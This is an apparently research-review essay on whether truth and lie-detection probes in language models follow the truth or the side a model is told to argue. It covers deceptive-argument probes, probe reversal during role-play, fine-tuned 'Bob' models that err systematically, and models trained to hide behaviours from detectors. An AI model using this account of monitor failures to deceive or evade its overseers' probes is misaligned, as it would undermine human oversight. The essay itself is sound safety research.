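Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained probes to separate deceptive arguments from honest ones, and took the probes' readings at the end of each argument. Their abstract mentions Llama and Qwen models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, but the six models in their methods section all belong to the Qwen 2.5 family. Four are ordinary chat models and two are DeepSeek reasoning models, which reason at length before answering.

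They took questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, in subjects such as business ethics, nutrition and US foreign policy. They reduced each question to a right and a wrong option, and each model wrote a separate argument for each option. In the prompt, they allowed the model to put persuasiveness ahead of factual accuracy and forbade it to mention the other option. They counted an argument as deceptive if it defended the wrong option.

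Accuracy was about chance for the smallest models, 70–80% for the larger chat models and above 90% for the larger reasoning model. It peaked about two-thirds of the way through each network. Combining activations from several tokens gave worse results than using the last token alone.

Both kinds of argument came from the same prompt with a different option filled in, so the probe couldn't succeed by detecting an instruction to deceive. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that some probes respond to a deceptive prompt whether or not the model carries out the deception.

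However, the probe could still have learned from the wording. In one example, the question is what a strategic alliance is. The wrong option is "Formal agreement to share knowledge", while the right one, which describes firms that commit to exchanging resources to make products or services, is longer and more specific. An earlier draft of *Caught in the Act* includes the model's argument for the wrong option, which is that sharing knowledge encourages innovation and builds trust. If right options tend to be more precise, arguments for them will be too, and a probe could detect that precision without detecting anything about what the model believes.

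Boxo and colleagues ran two checks on what their probes had learned. They traced which words of an argument raised or lowered the probe's score, and they tested how many separate directions a probe could use. For the second check, they trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process on what remained. They found about 20 usable directions in the 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in two of the larger models. This shows the information is abundant, but a difference in writing style could also produce many such directions.

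GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also judged the arguments from the text, and GPT-4o was usually 10–20% more accurate. That comparison can't show whether there is a stylistic cue, because GPT-4o can identify a wrong answer using facts learned in training. A classifier that only counts words would better test how much the wording reveals.

Another difficulty is that the label comes from MMLU's answer key, and Boxo and colleagues don't report first asking the models for their own answers. If a small model didn't know the right answers, its "deceptive" arguments were often no less sincere than its honest ones, which may partly explain why the probes failed on small models. Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that soliciting incorrect arguments may not capture true deception.

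A side swap would need little new data, because arguments for both sides already exist. After each argument, a researcher would append both options as test statements and score them with a truth probe trained on other material. If the correct option about strategic alliances scores higher after both arguments, the probe is tracking something more stable than the argued side. If the higher-scoring option changes with the argument, the probe is tracking the argued side, even if it sorted the original arguments well.

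### Gemma on opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues came closest to a side swap with a truth probe, working mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight chat model from Google. They had a language model write yes/no questions on each topic and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was true, which made "yes" and "no" correct equally often. They checked the results by hand. Some questions were generic, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" Others were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences).

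They trained logistic-regression probes on 90% of the generic questions and used the rest to help choose a layer. To summarise a probe's performance on a set of questions Q, they added up its margins:

margin = Σ [ φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻) ]

The sum runs over the questions q in the set, where a⁺ is the factual answer, a⁻ is the non-factual one, and φ is the probe's raw score for an answer after its question. For one question, the sum is the margin used so far. Over a set, it can hide mistakes, since margins of 5 and −2 add up to 3 even though the probe ranks the answers to one question wrongly. The sum also grows with the number of questions, so comparing sets of different sizes requires an average.

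Their first test was a short prompt in which the user says that today is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model's scripted reply is that it is not opposite day and that it won't reverse its answers, which follows the instruction because the reply is itself reversed. Two questions with wrong answers follow, and one of the answers is that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun.

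Gemma's own answers to general factual questions went from 99.0% correct with no prior context to 11.8% after this prompt. Guessing would score 50%, so the model was reversing its answers, as instructed.

The separation between factual and non-factual answers also reversed for a probe trained without the opposite-day prompt. The first exchange substantially weakened the separation, and the next two reversed it. A probe for ethical answers showed the same pattern. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that these probes had learned which answer counts as correct behaviour, so they added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data and used the resulting probe for their main experiments.

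### Conversations that reverse the probe

The retrained probe still reversed in longer conversations. Lampinen and colleagues replayed two such conversations to Gemma as though it had taken part in them. One, from earlier published research, was about the model's consciousness. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. After each turn, they scored both answers to generic questions and to questions on the conversation's topic.

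The margin stayed roughly the same on generic questions. On questions about the topic, it became negative in both conversations, meaning the probe scored the non-factual answers higher than the factual ones. The reversal appeared at about the first layers where factuality was reliably readable and persisted through the later ones, so choosing a different layer wouldn't have avoided it.

Gemma's answers changed in a similar pattern. These are the percentages it got right:

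| Questions | No context | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The usual safety check, testing the probe on general facts in the middle of either conversation, would have missed this problem. The probe would have done well on those facts while ranking the answers to the disputed questions the wrong way round. Reference statements can therefore show that a probe still separates truth from falsehood in general, but not that it does so on the question under debate.

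The table is also hard to interpret because Gemma gave the false answers itself. The conversation may have changed Gemma's beliefs, in which case the probe tracked them correctly. Or Gemma may have been playing a role, and the probe tracked that role.

### An argument with two sides

To see how quickly the probe's readings could change, Lampinen and colleagues used a script in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious, one claiming that they are and the other that they aren't. After a few turns, the readings clearly swung back and forth toward whichever side Gemma was playing.

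If the arguments were gradually persuading Gemma, the readings would probably drift towards one answer rather than reverse each time the speaker changed. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the shifts come from the model playing a role, not from a more fundamental change in its knowledge or beliefs. That seems the better explanation, and it implies that such a probe may not show what a model believes while it is arguing an assigned side.

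The experiment falls short of a controlled side swap. Both sides speak in one growing transcript, so the context is never the same for both, and the latest speech presumably supports the side Gemma is playing when the probe is read. That speech, rather than the assigned role, could therefore cause the oscillation. The topic is also disputed, so a researcher can record what a model says by default about its own consciousness but can't check the answer as one can check where Toronto is. A cleaner version would use factual questions and run the script again with the roles exchanged.

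Other results support the role-play explanation. The readings changed much less when the model wrote a science-fiction story at a user's request. A story about a civilisation inside the sun had very little effect, and one about a conscious language model named Gemma had somewhat more. Lampinen and colleagues also ended the chakras conversation with an added exchange in which the user says the model was being evaluated and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin on chakras questions moved much of the way back but remained below zero. The margin on generic questions unexpectedly shrank, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

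The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed similar but somewhat weaker reversals. The 4-billion version showed little change, possibly because it is worse at using a long context. Qwen3 14B, from a different developer, reproduced the opposite-day result. However, it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly with no context, about the rate of guessing, so the researchers didn't run the conversations on it.

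Finding the direction without labels didn't help. Lampinen and colleagues ran contrast-consistent search 100 times and kept the 70 runs whose directions classified generic questions well in a short prompt. After a long conversation, these directions usually did worse than chance on questions about its topic, and many also failed on generic questions.

The evidence comes from a small number of conversations, because each one needs its own set of questions. Lampinen and colleagues also point out that asking a question may change the role the model is playing. In a debate, a test question from a new user could prompt the model to drop its assigned side and answer as an ordinary assistant. A researcher can guard against this by testing two versions, one where the judge asks the question during the debate and one where a user asks it afterwards.

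### Replayed and self-generated arguments

Gemma didn't write most of the conversations in these experiments. Replaying a fixed script suits a side swap because every model receives the same speeches, the researcher can match them in length and quality, and the model can't spoil the comparison by conceding. When a model writes its own speeches, each assignment produces a different text, and the researcher has to check that the model argued for the assigned side.

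But a model doesn't necessarily treat a replayed speech as its own. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that chat models can recognise their own output. Inserting text that departs from what the model was going to write makes its next predictions more uncertain, and when asked, the model can report that someone else supplied the words. It therefore behaves differently after inserted text than after text it wrote itself.

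In a side swap, this effect could be stronger on one side than the other. A scripted speech for Canada probably resembles what the model would have written unprompted, while a speech for the United States doesn't. The United States speech would then be more surprising, and a change in the margin might reflect that surprise.

For convenience, *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) trained its probes on the activations of a model that hadn't generated the conversations. This can work for detecting a persuasion strategy, which is present in the text. But it can't show whether the original speaker believed what it said, because the activations come from a different model.

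Lampinen and colleagues tested whether replaying mattered by holding the consciousness conversation again with Gemma writing its own replies. They changed the user's messages only where Gemma's answers required it. The readings reversed in much the same way, which is reassuring about replay. But this check covers only one conversation, and they didn't repeat the two-sided argument with speeches the model wrote itself.

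A researcher can combine the methods by having the model write a speech for each side, then replaying both speeches under both assignments. The text is responsible if the margin follows the speech even when the assignment contradicts it, and the instruction is responsible if the margin follows the assignment whichever speech comes after it. The mismatched combinations are unusual inputs for a model, so they work better as a check than as the main experiment.

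### Groups of models without a judge

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have read truth probes during a judged debate or consultancy with the sides swapped. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) surveys research on groups of models, including probes for collusion, compromised agents and coalitions. Ni and Zou come closest, but their models exchange answers in rounds without a judge.

The questions have an unstated middle step. To name the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Familia, a model has to work out "Spain" and then "Madrid". The model first answers alone, and the researchers keep only the questions it answers correctly. Scripted peers then unanimously give a wrong answer, such as Rome. If the model switches to Rome, the researchers check whether its activations still represent Spain, which the transcript never mentions.

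For this, Ni and Zou use the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation from a middle layer into the words the model is disposed to say. Their score is how often the original middle step ranks among the top 100 tokens, minus the same figure for an unrelated entity. Among models that gave in, the score was 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.24 for Gemma-4-E4B, 0.22 for Qwen3.6-27B and 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B. The first three evidently still represented the premise of the answer they gave up, although Ni and Zou note that representing a premise isn't the same as believing it.

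One of Ni and Zou's control conditions is closer to an assigned side than peer pressure is. In it, a coordinator orders every model to state a given answer whatever it believes. The models had scored between 0.48 and 0.79 when they answered alone. Under orders, they almost always complied, and the score fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to between 0.00 and 0.04 in the other three. Ni and Zou argue that a model under orders needn't work out its own answer, so a score near zero doesn't show that it has abandoned a belief.

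The same could happen to a debater whose prompt assigns its side in the first line. Test statements reduce the problem by showing the model both answers, but it need not assess them. If a margin falls to zero when the model defends the wrong side, the model's belief may have changed, or the model may not be considering the question.

Ni and Zou also varied whether the model could see its own first answer. Qwen3.5-4B gave in to its peers on 8% of questions when it could see that answer and on 89% when it couldn't. Both halves of a side swap in a multi-round debate should therefore show the model the same amount of its own earlier writing, and neither should include an answer it gave before receiving its side.

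## Measuring whether a probe follows the argued side or the truth

Suppose a model defends the correct answer in 90 of 100 consultancy transcripts. A probe that detects only which answer the model is arguing for will pick the correct answer in those 90 and the wrong one in the other 10, so it scores 90% on truth. A probe that tracks the truth but errs on one question in ten also scores 90%. If the model defends the correct answer in only 50 of the 100 transcripts, the side-only probe drops to 50%, while the truth-tracking probe stays at about 90%. On just the transcripts where the model defends the wrong answer, the side-only probe scores 0%.

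Researchers can remove the correlation between the assigned side and the truth by assigning the correct answer in exactly half the runs, which a side swap does automatically. The correlation returns if the model picks its own side. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 88% of Kenton and colleagues' article questions correctly, so if it had defended its own answers, a probe that tracked only the side would have matched the truth 88% of the time.

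Existing probes have failed in a similar way. In one dataset that von Klinski and colleagues used, the system prompt alone was enough to predict whether an answer was true, and a lie-detection probe reached an AUROC of 0.901. When true and false answers appeared under the same prompt, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.328, which is worse than chance.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is what a restricted part of the input can predict by itself, and the ceiling is what the whole input can predict. The useful figure is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

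(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg mostly applies this to the share of variance explained, but it also works for accuracy. Here the floor is the accuracy that can be reached from the assigned side alone. If the assigned side is true in 90 of 100 cases, the floor is 90%, and a probe that scores 92% covers only a fifth of the gap between the floor and a perfect score. If it is true in 50 of 100, the floor is 50%, and the same score covers 84% of the gap. A classifier that sees only the words of the speech would supply a second floor. Garg compared four influential probing studies with floors of this second kind and found that some of their claims held up, while the text alone largely explained others.

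### The truth effect and the side effect

A side swap gives four scores for each question, because each answer is argued in one run and unargued in the other. These are invented scores for the Toronto question:

| | Argued | Not argued |
|---|---|---|
| True answer (Canada) | 3 | 1 |
| False answer (the United States) | 0 | −2 |

The truth effect is how much higher the true answer scores than the false one, averaged over the two assignments:

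truth effect = ½ [(true argued + true unargued) − (false argued + false unargued)]
= ½ [(3 + 1) − (0 − 2)] = 3

The side effect is how much higher an answer scores when the model is arguing for it, averaged over the two answers:

side effect = ½ [(true argued + false argued) − (true unargued + false unargued)]
= ½ [(3 + 0) − (1 − 2)] = 2

The margin is 3 − (−2) = 5 when the model defends Canada and 1 − 0 = 1 when it defends the United States. In general, the margin is the truth effect plus the side effect when the model defends the true answer, and the truth effect minus the side effect when it defends the false one. The probe ranks Canada first both times, so its accuracy is perfect, even though arguing for an answer raises its score by 2. If the side effect rose to 4 with the truth effect still at 3, the margins would be 7 and −1, and the probe would give the higher score to whichever answer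 the model was defending.

In the simplified algebra used earlier, truth and side add vectors **u** and **v** to the activation. For a probe with weights **w**, the truth effect is 2**w** · **u** and the side effect is 2**w** · **v**, so the probe has no side effect if **w** is perpendicular to **v**.

The two effects also separate the four patterns in the earlier table of invented margins, all of which had a neutral margin of 4:

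| Margin when defending Canada | Margin when defending the United States | Truth effect | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 9 | −1 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the truth effect equals the neutral margin, the debate prompt has not weakened the probe overall, and any change comes from the assigned side. In the last row, the side has no effect, but the truth effect has dropped from 4 to 1, so something about the debate prompt has weakened the probe.

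All four average scores are worth reporting, because the margins alone don't show whether arguing raises both answers' scores equally. Scores of 3.5 (true, argued), 0.5 (true, unargued), −0.5 (false, argued) and −1.5 (false, unargued) also give margins of 5 and 1, but here arguing adds 3 to the true answer's score and only 1 to the false one's. This might happen if the model's own case for the true answer persuades it more.

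Averages over many questions, like summed margins, can hide cases where the ranking changes with the assigned side, so a researcher should also report the share of questions on which this happens. To compare probes with different scales, the researcher can either calibrate the scores first or divide the side effect by the truth effect, which gives 2/3 for the Toronto scores.

To measure belief on questions where the model's default belief is wrong, a researcher should put the model's default answer in the "true" row. The method also works with other factors. Sturgeon and colleagues crossed truth with whether a historical character would have endorsed a statement, and adding a distractor opinion as a third factor would turn the four cells into eight.

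### Scoring the disagreement cases

In disagreement cases, the argued answers are exactly the false ones. An AUROC of 1 means that the probe scores every true answer above every false one, so it follows the truth perfectly. An AUROC of 0 means that the ranking is reversed and the probe follows the argued side perfectly.

A value of 0.5 may mean that the probe is producing noise, or that it follows the truth on half the questions and the argued side on the other half. A plot of the margins can help distinguish these cases, since noise tends to give one cluster around zero, while a mixture gives two, one on each side of zero.

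The margin compares the true and false answers to the same question, while the AUROC also compares answers across questions, so the two measures can give different results. Suppose the true and false answers to one question score 1 and 0, and those to another score −4 and −5 because something in the wording lowers both. Both margins are 1, so the probe ranks both pairs correctly. But the true answer at −4 scores below the false answer at 0, so only three of the four comparisons are correct and the AUROC is 0.75. The share of positive margins is more relevant if an overseer will always have both answers to score, and the AUROC is more relevant if the probe has to score a single statement without its counterpart.

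An unbalanced dataset also leaves few disagreement cases to measure. If a probe gets 8 out of 10 right, a 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 49% to 94%. For 40 out of 50, it runs from about 67% to 89%.

### Splitting the data and estimating uncertainty

The four scores for a question share most of their content, so they must stay together in either the training set or the test set. If a researcher randomly assigns 80% of individual scores to training, each test score has a 99% chance (1 − 0.2³) of having at least one of the other three scores for its question in the training set. The probe could then do well partly by memorising that "Toronto is in Canada" is true. Questions about the same story should also stay together, since the model's input contains the same text for each.

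The same separation applies when choosing a layer or any other setting. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tuned their lie detectors on about 3,000 samples and evaluated them on about 5,000 others, with no questions or instruction prompts in common.

Repeated readings of one question carry less information than the same number of readings from different questions. Suppose a researcher probes 100 questions where the argued side and the truth differ, after each of three rounds, using two wordings of the test statement, and the probe is right 80% of the time. If all 600 readings were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. If the six readings for each question always agree, the sample is effectively 100 independent observations, and the margin of error is about 8 points.

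A cluster bootstrap accounts for the dependence between readings from the same question. The researcher draws 100 questions at random with replacement, keeps every reading for each question drawn, and recalculates the AUROC or the effects. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results forms the 95% confidence interval. For the truth and side effects, a simpler method is to calculate each effect once per question. The standard error is then the standard deviation across questions divided by the square root of the number of questions.

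Neither method accounts for the wording of the prompt that assigns the side. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found that such wording can matter far more than the number of test items. The probes were meant to detect whether a model recognises that someone is testing it. Each was a difference in means between prompts that announced an evaluation and prompts that resembled ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and built a direction from each of the 36 possible pairs, using the same task text throughout.

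Two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 when they came from the same pair of wordings but different halves of the items, and 0.37 when they came from different pairs of wordings. On four Qwen2.5 models, the choice of wording determined whether larger models seemed more or less aware of being tested. With one pair of wordings, a comparison between the models had a reliability of 0.018, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Unlimited items would have raised it only to 0.021, but unlimited wordings would have raised it to 0.541.

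These results come from small models and a different concept, and swapping sides on one model is a less demanding test of a probe than comparing models. Still, a researcher who tests only one phrasing of "defend this answer" can't tell how much of the effect of the assigned side is due to that phrasing. Testing several phrasings, each with both side assignments, would show this.

### Random baselines

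A randomly chosen direction can separate true from false statements with an AUROC above 0.5, so 0.5 isn't always the right baseline. This may happen if truth affects many entries of the activation, or if the true and false statements differ in some incidental way.

Contrast-consistent search finds a line through activation space but doesn't determine which end means "true", so researchers use a few labels to choose the probe's sign. This choice alone can raise the average score of random probes. Suppose four random probes have AUROCs of 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.75, which average about 0.53. Flipping the sign of any probe below 0.5 gives 0.70, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.75, which average 0.65.

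To build a fair baseline, a researcher draws many random directions, fixes each one's sign with the labels used for the real probe, and scores them all on the same test. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) did this with ten million random probes in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They concluded that directions which separate true from false reasonably well are somewhat common, including directions that still do so when the model's output is wrong. In a debate experiment, a researcher could also measure the effect of truth and the effect of the argued side on each random direction. If truth has the larger effect on many of them too, the researcher can learn little about the probe's training from its success.

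Noël built directions designed to carry no information about evaluation, yet they reproduced a substantial fraction of the published scores. The two classes of test prompt differed so much in surface features that almost any direction could partly separate them. True and false answers in decorrelated data should differ less in surface features, but researchers still have to check that they do.

A related control randomises the model instead of the probe. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) replaced all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals. The AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the real model. This shows that the probes rely on something the model learned in training, but that could equally be a feature for the argued side or one for truth.

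### Models trained to err for "Bob"

The random probes were a side check in Mallen and colleagues' main experiment, which is still the fullest test of whether a truth probe keeps working when a model's output is systematically wrong. They took eight models, all now old (Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B and six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters), and fine-tuned each one separately on 12 datasets of questions with two possible answers, which gave 96 fine-tuned models. They trained each model to answer correctly if the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular kind of mistake if "Bob" appeared.

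Bob's mistakes follow rules that a confused person might plausibly use:

| Question | Correct rule | Bob's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Its latitude is above zero | Its longitude is above zero |
| Is this city the capital of its region? | It is the capital | It has the region's largest population |
| Did this person write this book? | The name is right | The first name is right |
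| Is this sum correct? | The result is right | The result is the true sum with its first digit raised by one |

Bob says a city is in the Northern Hemisphere if its longitude is positive. Toronto's longitude is negative, so he wrongly says it isn't. His rule happens to give the correct answer for Tokyo, whose longitude is positive. Only Toronto is a disagreement case, because Bob's answer there differs from the truth.

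The plausible rules make this a harder and more informative test than reversing every answer. A model that has to give the opposite of the truth must first work out the truth, so finding the truth in its activations would be unsurprising. This applies to the deceptive prompts that Long and colleagues used. But a model can apply Bob's longitude rule without considering the latitude. If a probe still finds the correct answer, the model has represented something it didn't need for its output.

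Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on prompts containing "Alice", where the correct answer and the model's output coincide, so a probe could learn to predict either one. They then applied the probes to prompts containing "Bob" and calculated the AUROC on the cases where the two characters' answers differ. The probes mostly kept predicting the correct answers, even though the models gave Bob's.

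In the reverse transfer, probes trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts didn't simply switch to the model's output in Alice's prompts either. The models apparently represented both characters' answers whichever name was present. Persistence across prompts therefore doesn't show that a probe tracks the truth, because a representation of Bob's mistakes can persist too.

### How much of the gap the probes recovered

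To summarise how well the probes transferred, Mallen and colleagues used the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (AUROC − AUROC of floor) / (AUROC of ceiling − AUROC of floor)

PGR compares the transferred probe's performance in Bob's prompts with a ceiling and a floor. The ceiling is a probe trained with correct labels on the final layer in Alice's prompts. The floor is a probe trained with Bob's labels on the final layer in Bob's prompts. A PGR of 1 means the transferred probe does as well in Bob's prompts as a probe can do when the model is answering correctly, and a PGR of 0 means it does no better than a probe trained with Bob's labels.

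Seven probing methods gave these averages. In the last column, the researchers trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's:

| Method | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
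| Difference in means | 76% | 69% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 73% | 60% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 66% | 54% |
| Clustering of contrast pairs | 66% | 54% |

The transfer to harder questions matters because researchers can usually check a model's honesty only on questions that people can answer. For this transfer, the average AUROC was 0.53 for the floor and 0.87 for the ceiling. The best method reached 0.79, about 75% of the way from the floor to the ceiling.

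The 89% is the share of the gap between floor and ceiling that the probe recovers, not the share of disagreement cases it gets right. On those cases alone, a probe that followed Bob perfectly would have an AUROC of 0. The floor of 0.53 suggests that the calculation covers all of Bob's questions, including those on which he is right. The ratio is also unreliable when the floor and ceiling are close. For the hard questions about capitals, they were 0.89 and 0.93, and the PGRs ranged from −0.93 to −8.43. Bob's rule for capitals was evidently hard for the models to learn, so there was hardly any gap to recover.

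The methods that don't need truth labels did worse when fitted directly on Bob's hard questions, although being able to do this was supposed to be their advantage. When the researchers fitted contrast-consistent search on all the data, its PGR on Bob's hard questions fell from 54% to 15%.

The unsupervised methods were also sensitive to wording. In a test with Mistral 7B, Mallen and colleagues replaced their single prompt format with ten or more varied ones. The PGR of contrast-consistent search on Bob's hard questions fell from 67% to about zero, while that of logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. Debate speeches vary much more than these prompts, which is another reason to prefer probes trained with labels.

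In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) repeated the experiment on Mamba 2.8B, which has a different architecture from most language models, and on a transformer of similar size. Probes trained on Alice's prompts again tended to predict the correct answers on Bob's. Difference-in-means probes had an AUROC on Bob's hard questions of 0.78 for Mamba and 0.75 for the transformer. Belrose worked on both studies, and the second reused the first one's datasets and most of its code, so it extends the result to new models more than it independently confirms it.

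### Middle and late layers

In the middle layers, Mallen and colleagues' logistic-regression probes trained on Alice's prompts tended to follow the truth in Bob's. In later layers, the probes were less predictable, and some followed the model's output instead. These late-layer probes still worked well on Alice's prompts, so accuracy there did not predict whether a probe would follow the truth in Bob's.

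The late layers still contained the correct answer. A new probe trained on Bob's final-layer activations with the correct labels reached an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 in Alice's prompts. But a probe trained on Alice's prompts didn't always find the right direction for Bob's. This would be expected if late layers mainly prepare the next word. In Alice's prompts, the next word matches the correct answer, so a probe can use a direction for either.

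Mallen and colleagues proposed a rule for choosing a layer without looking at Bob's data. They take the earliest layer *l* whose AUROC on held-out Alice data satisfies

AUROC(*l*) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (best AUROC − 0.5)

If the best layer reaches 0.90, the threshold is 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.88, and the chosen layer is the first to reach it. Choosing a layer this way loses a little accuracy on ordinary data, but the layer is less tied to the output. All the PGRs in the table above come from layers chosen this way.

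Unsupervised probes seldom switched to following the output, and their accuracy on Alice's easy questions predicted fairly well how they would do on Bob's hard ones, but they were less accurate to begin with. Results for labelled probes depend heavily on the choice of layer, so researchers should report the effects of truth and of the argued side at every layer, not just the best one.

### A trained keyword and an instruction to argue

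It is tempting to treat Bob as a debater assigned the wrong answer, but the two situations differ in several ways.

The first difference is the task the model is given. In four of the 12 datasets, the question takes the form "Does Bob think that this city is in the Northern hemisphere?" Bob is defined by his mistakes, so "no" is arguably the right answer for Toronto. In the other datasets, the model fills in an answer after Bob's name. The model never has to assert something itself or persuade anyone. A debater, by contrast, has to write 150 words in support of its answer, and every later activation can depend on that text.

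A debate prompt also differs from the "Bob" prompt in stating the assigned answer outright, so the model could represent that answer from the early layers onwards. With "Bob", the model has to work out the wrong answer from the question, perhaps only in its later layers. If that is why probes on the middle layers followed the truth for Mallen and colleagues, they may not do so in a debate. In Lampinen and colleagues' role-played conversations, the reversal appeared at about the first layers where factuality was readable.

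Unlike an instruction, fine-tuning changes the model itself. Cooney and colleagues warn that a model trained to make a false statement may have learned it as a conditioned reflex, without representing it internally as false. They trained 13 models to hide particular behaviours, such as acting on a belief about the user's gender, and checked the models' written reasoning for signs that they knew what they were hiding. Three detectors that didn't use this reasoning had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies requested in a prompt, compared with 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so chance is 0.5.

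Training doesn't fully explain that drop. When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt instead of training to make models hide the belief about gender, two of the three detectors were still near chance. Only the third, a probe that reads the model's answer to "did you lie?", recovered to 0.85. Instructed and trained lies seem to differ inside the model, at least as measured by that probe.

Mallen and colleagues were also cautious about extending their result. They had trained every model on both characters' answers to the same narrow kind of question, which favored keeping both answers available. They thought it implausible that a model that had learned about a person from ordinary text would represent that person's views in most contexts. Nobody trains a debater on the opposing side's answer to each question, but a debater does have to anticipate its opponent, which might also lead it to keep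 both answers available.

A direct test would follow Mallen and colleagues' procedure, with instructions in place of names. The researcher would train a probe on runs with no assigned side, apply it to a side swap, and plot the truth and side effects at each layer. If debaters resemble the "Bob" models, the truth effect should be larger than the side effect in the middle layers, and the side effect should match or exceed it towards the final layers. If the side effect is already larger at the first layer where the probe works, choosing a different layer won't help.

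## Distractor opinions and irrelevant context

A side swap changes both what the model has to argue and which answer the prompt favors. If the probe's ranking follows the assignment, the cause could be the task of arguing or just the presence of text favoring an answer. To separate these, a researcher can add the opinion of someone outside the debate, such as "Sam thinks Toronto is in the United States", and choose Sam's answer at random.

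The researcher then scores the probe twice, once against the truth and once against Sam's answers. A probe that tracks the truth perfectly picks the true answer 100% of the time and Sam's answer 50% of the time. A probe that tracks Sam perfectly scores 50% and 100%, and one that tracks only noise scores 50% on both. Accuracy on the truth alone can't distinguish the last two. A probe that is right whenever Sam is right, and performs at chance otherwise, scores 75% on both.

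Choosing Sam's answer by coin toss makes it independent of the truth only on average. Sam will back the true answer exactly five times out of ten in only about a quarter of ten-question experiments. Running every question twice, once with each opinion, removes this imbalance.

### What contrast-consistent search looks for

The best-known distractor experiments tested contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues proposed for finding a truth direction without labels. The method relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to the same question. Not needing labels makes it appealing for questions whose answers people don't know.

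The model reads each question twice, once ending in "Yes" and once in "No". The researcher subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, does the same for the "No" versions, and divides by the spread. This removes the general difference between text that ends in "Yes" and text that ends in "No". A linear probe with a sigmoid then gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the sum of two terms over all the questions:

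consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 for every input, so the confidence term adds a penalty equal to the square of the smaller probability. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, and the loss is 0.05. With both at 0.5, the loss is 0.25. The probe's final output is the average of its two estimates of the probability that "Yes" is right, p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the first example, this is ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85.

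### Why the loss doesn't single out truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes/no feature of the questions can achieve the optimal loss of zero. Take two questions, "Is Toronto in Canada?" and "Is Paris in France?" The right answer to both is yes. One probe tracks the truth, and the other tracks whether the question mentions Canada:

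| Question | Truth probe: p⁺, p⁻ | "Mentions Canada" probe: p⁺, p⁻ |
|---|---|---|
| Is Toronto in Canada? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

The second probe is wrong about Paris, but its probabilities for that question add up to 1 and the smaller one is zero. Both terms of the loss are therefore zero for both probes, so the loss does not favor the first.

Their second theorem extends this to probes that are less than certain. For any probe and any set of questions, replacing p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ on those questions leaves the loss unchanged, provided the confidence term is slightly corrected. The original term rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1, so flipping 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.1 and 0.8 would lower it from 0.04 to 0.01. The corrected term squares the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, so it is 0.01 in both cases.

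The theorems show that such probes exist in principle, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. The method could still work if truth were always the most prominent feature in a model's activations. Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to test whether it is.

### Random words, Alice and Professor Smith

The researchers used three models, all now old: Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters, T5 with 11 billion, and a version of T5 fine-tuned to follow instructions. The datasets were IMDb film reviews, BoolQ yes/no questions about a passage, and DBpedia descriptions to sort by topic. They trained each probe from 50 random starting points. They tested contrast-consistent search and two standard ways of finding structure in unlabelled data, principal component analysis and k-means. Principal component analysis finds the direction of greatest variation, and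 k-means sorts the data into clusters.

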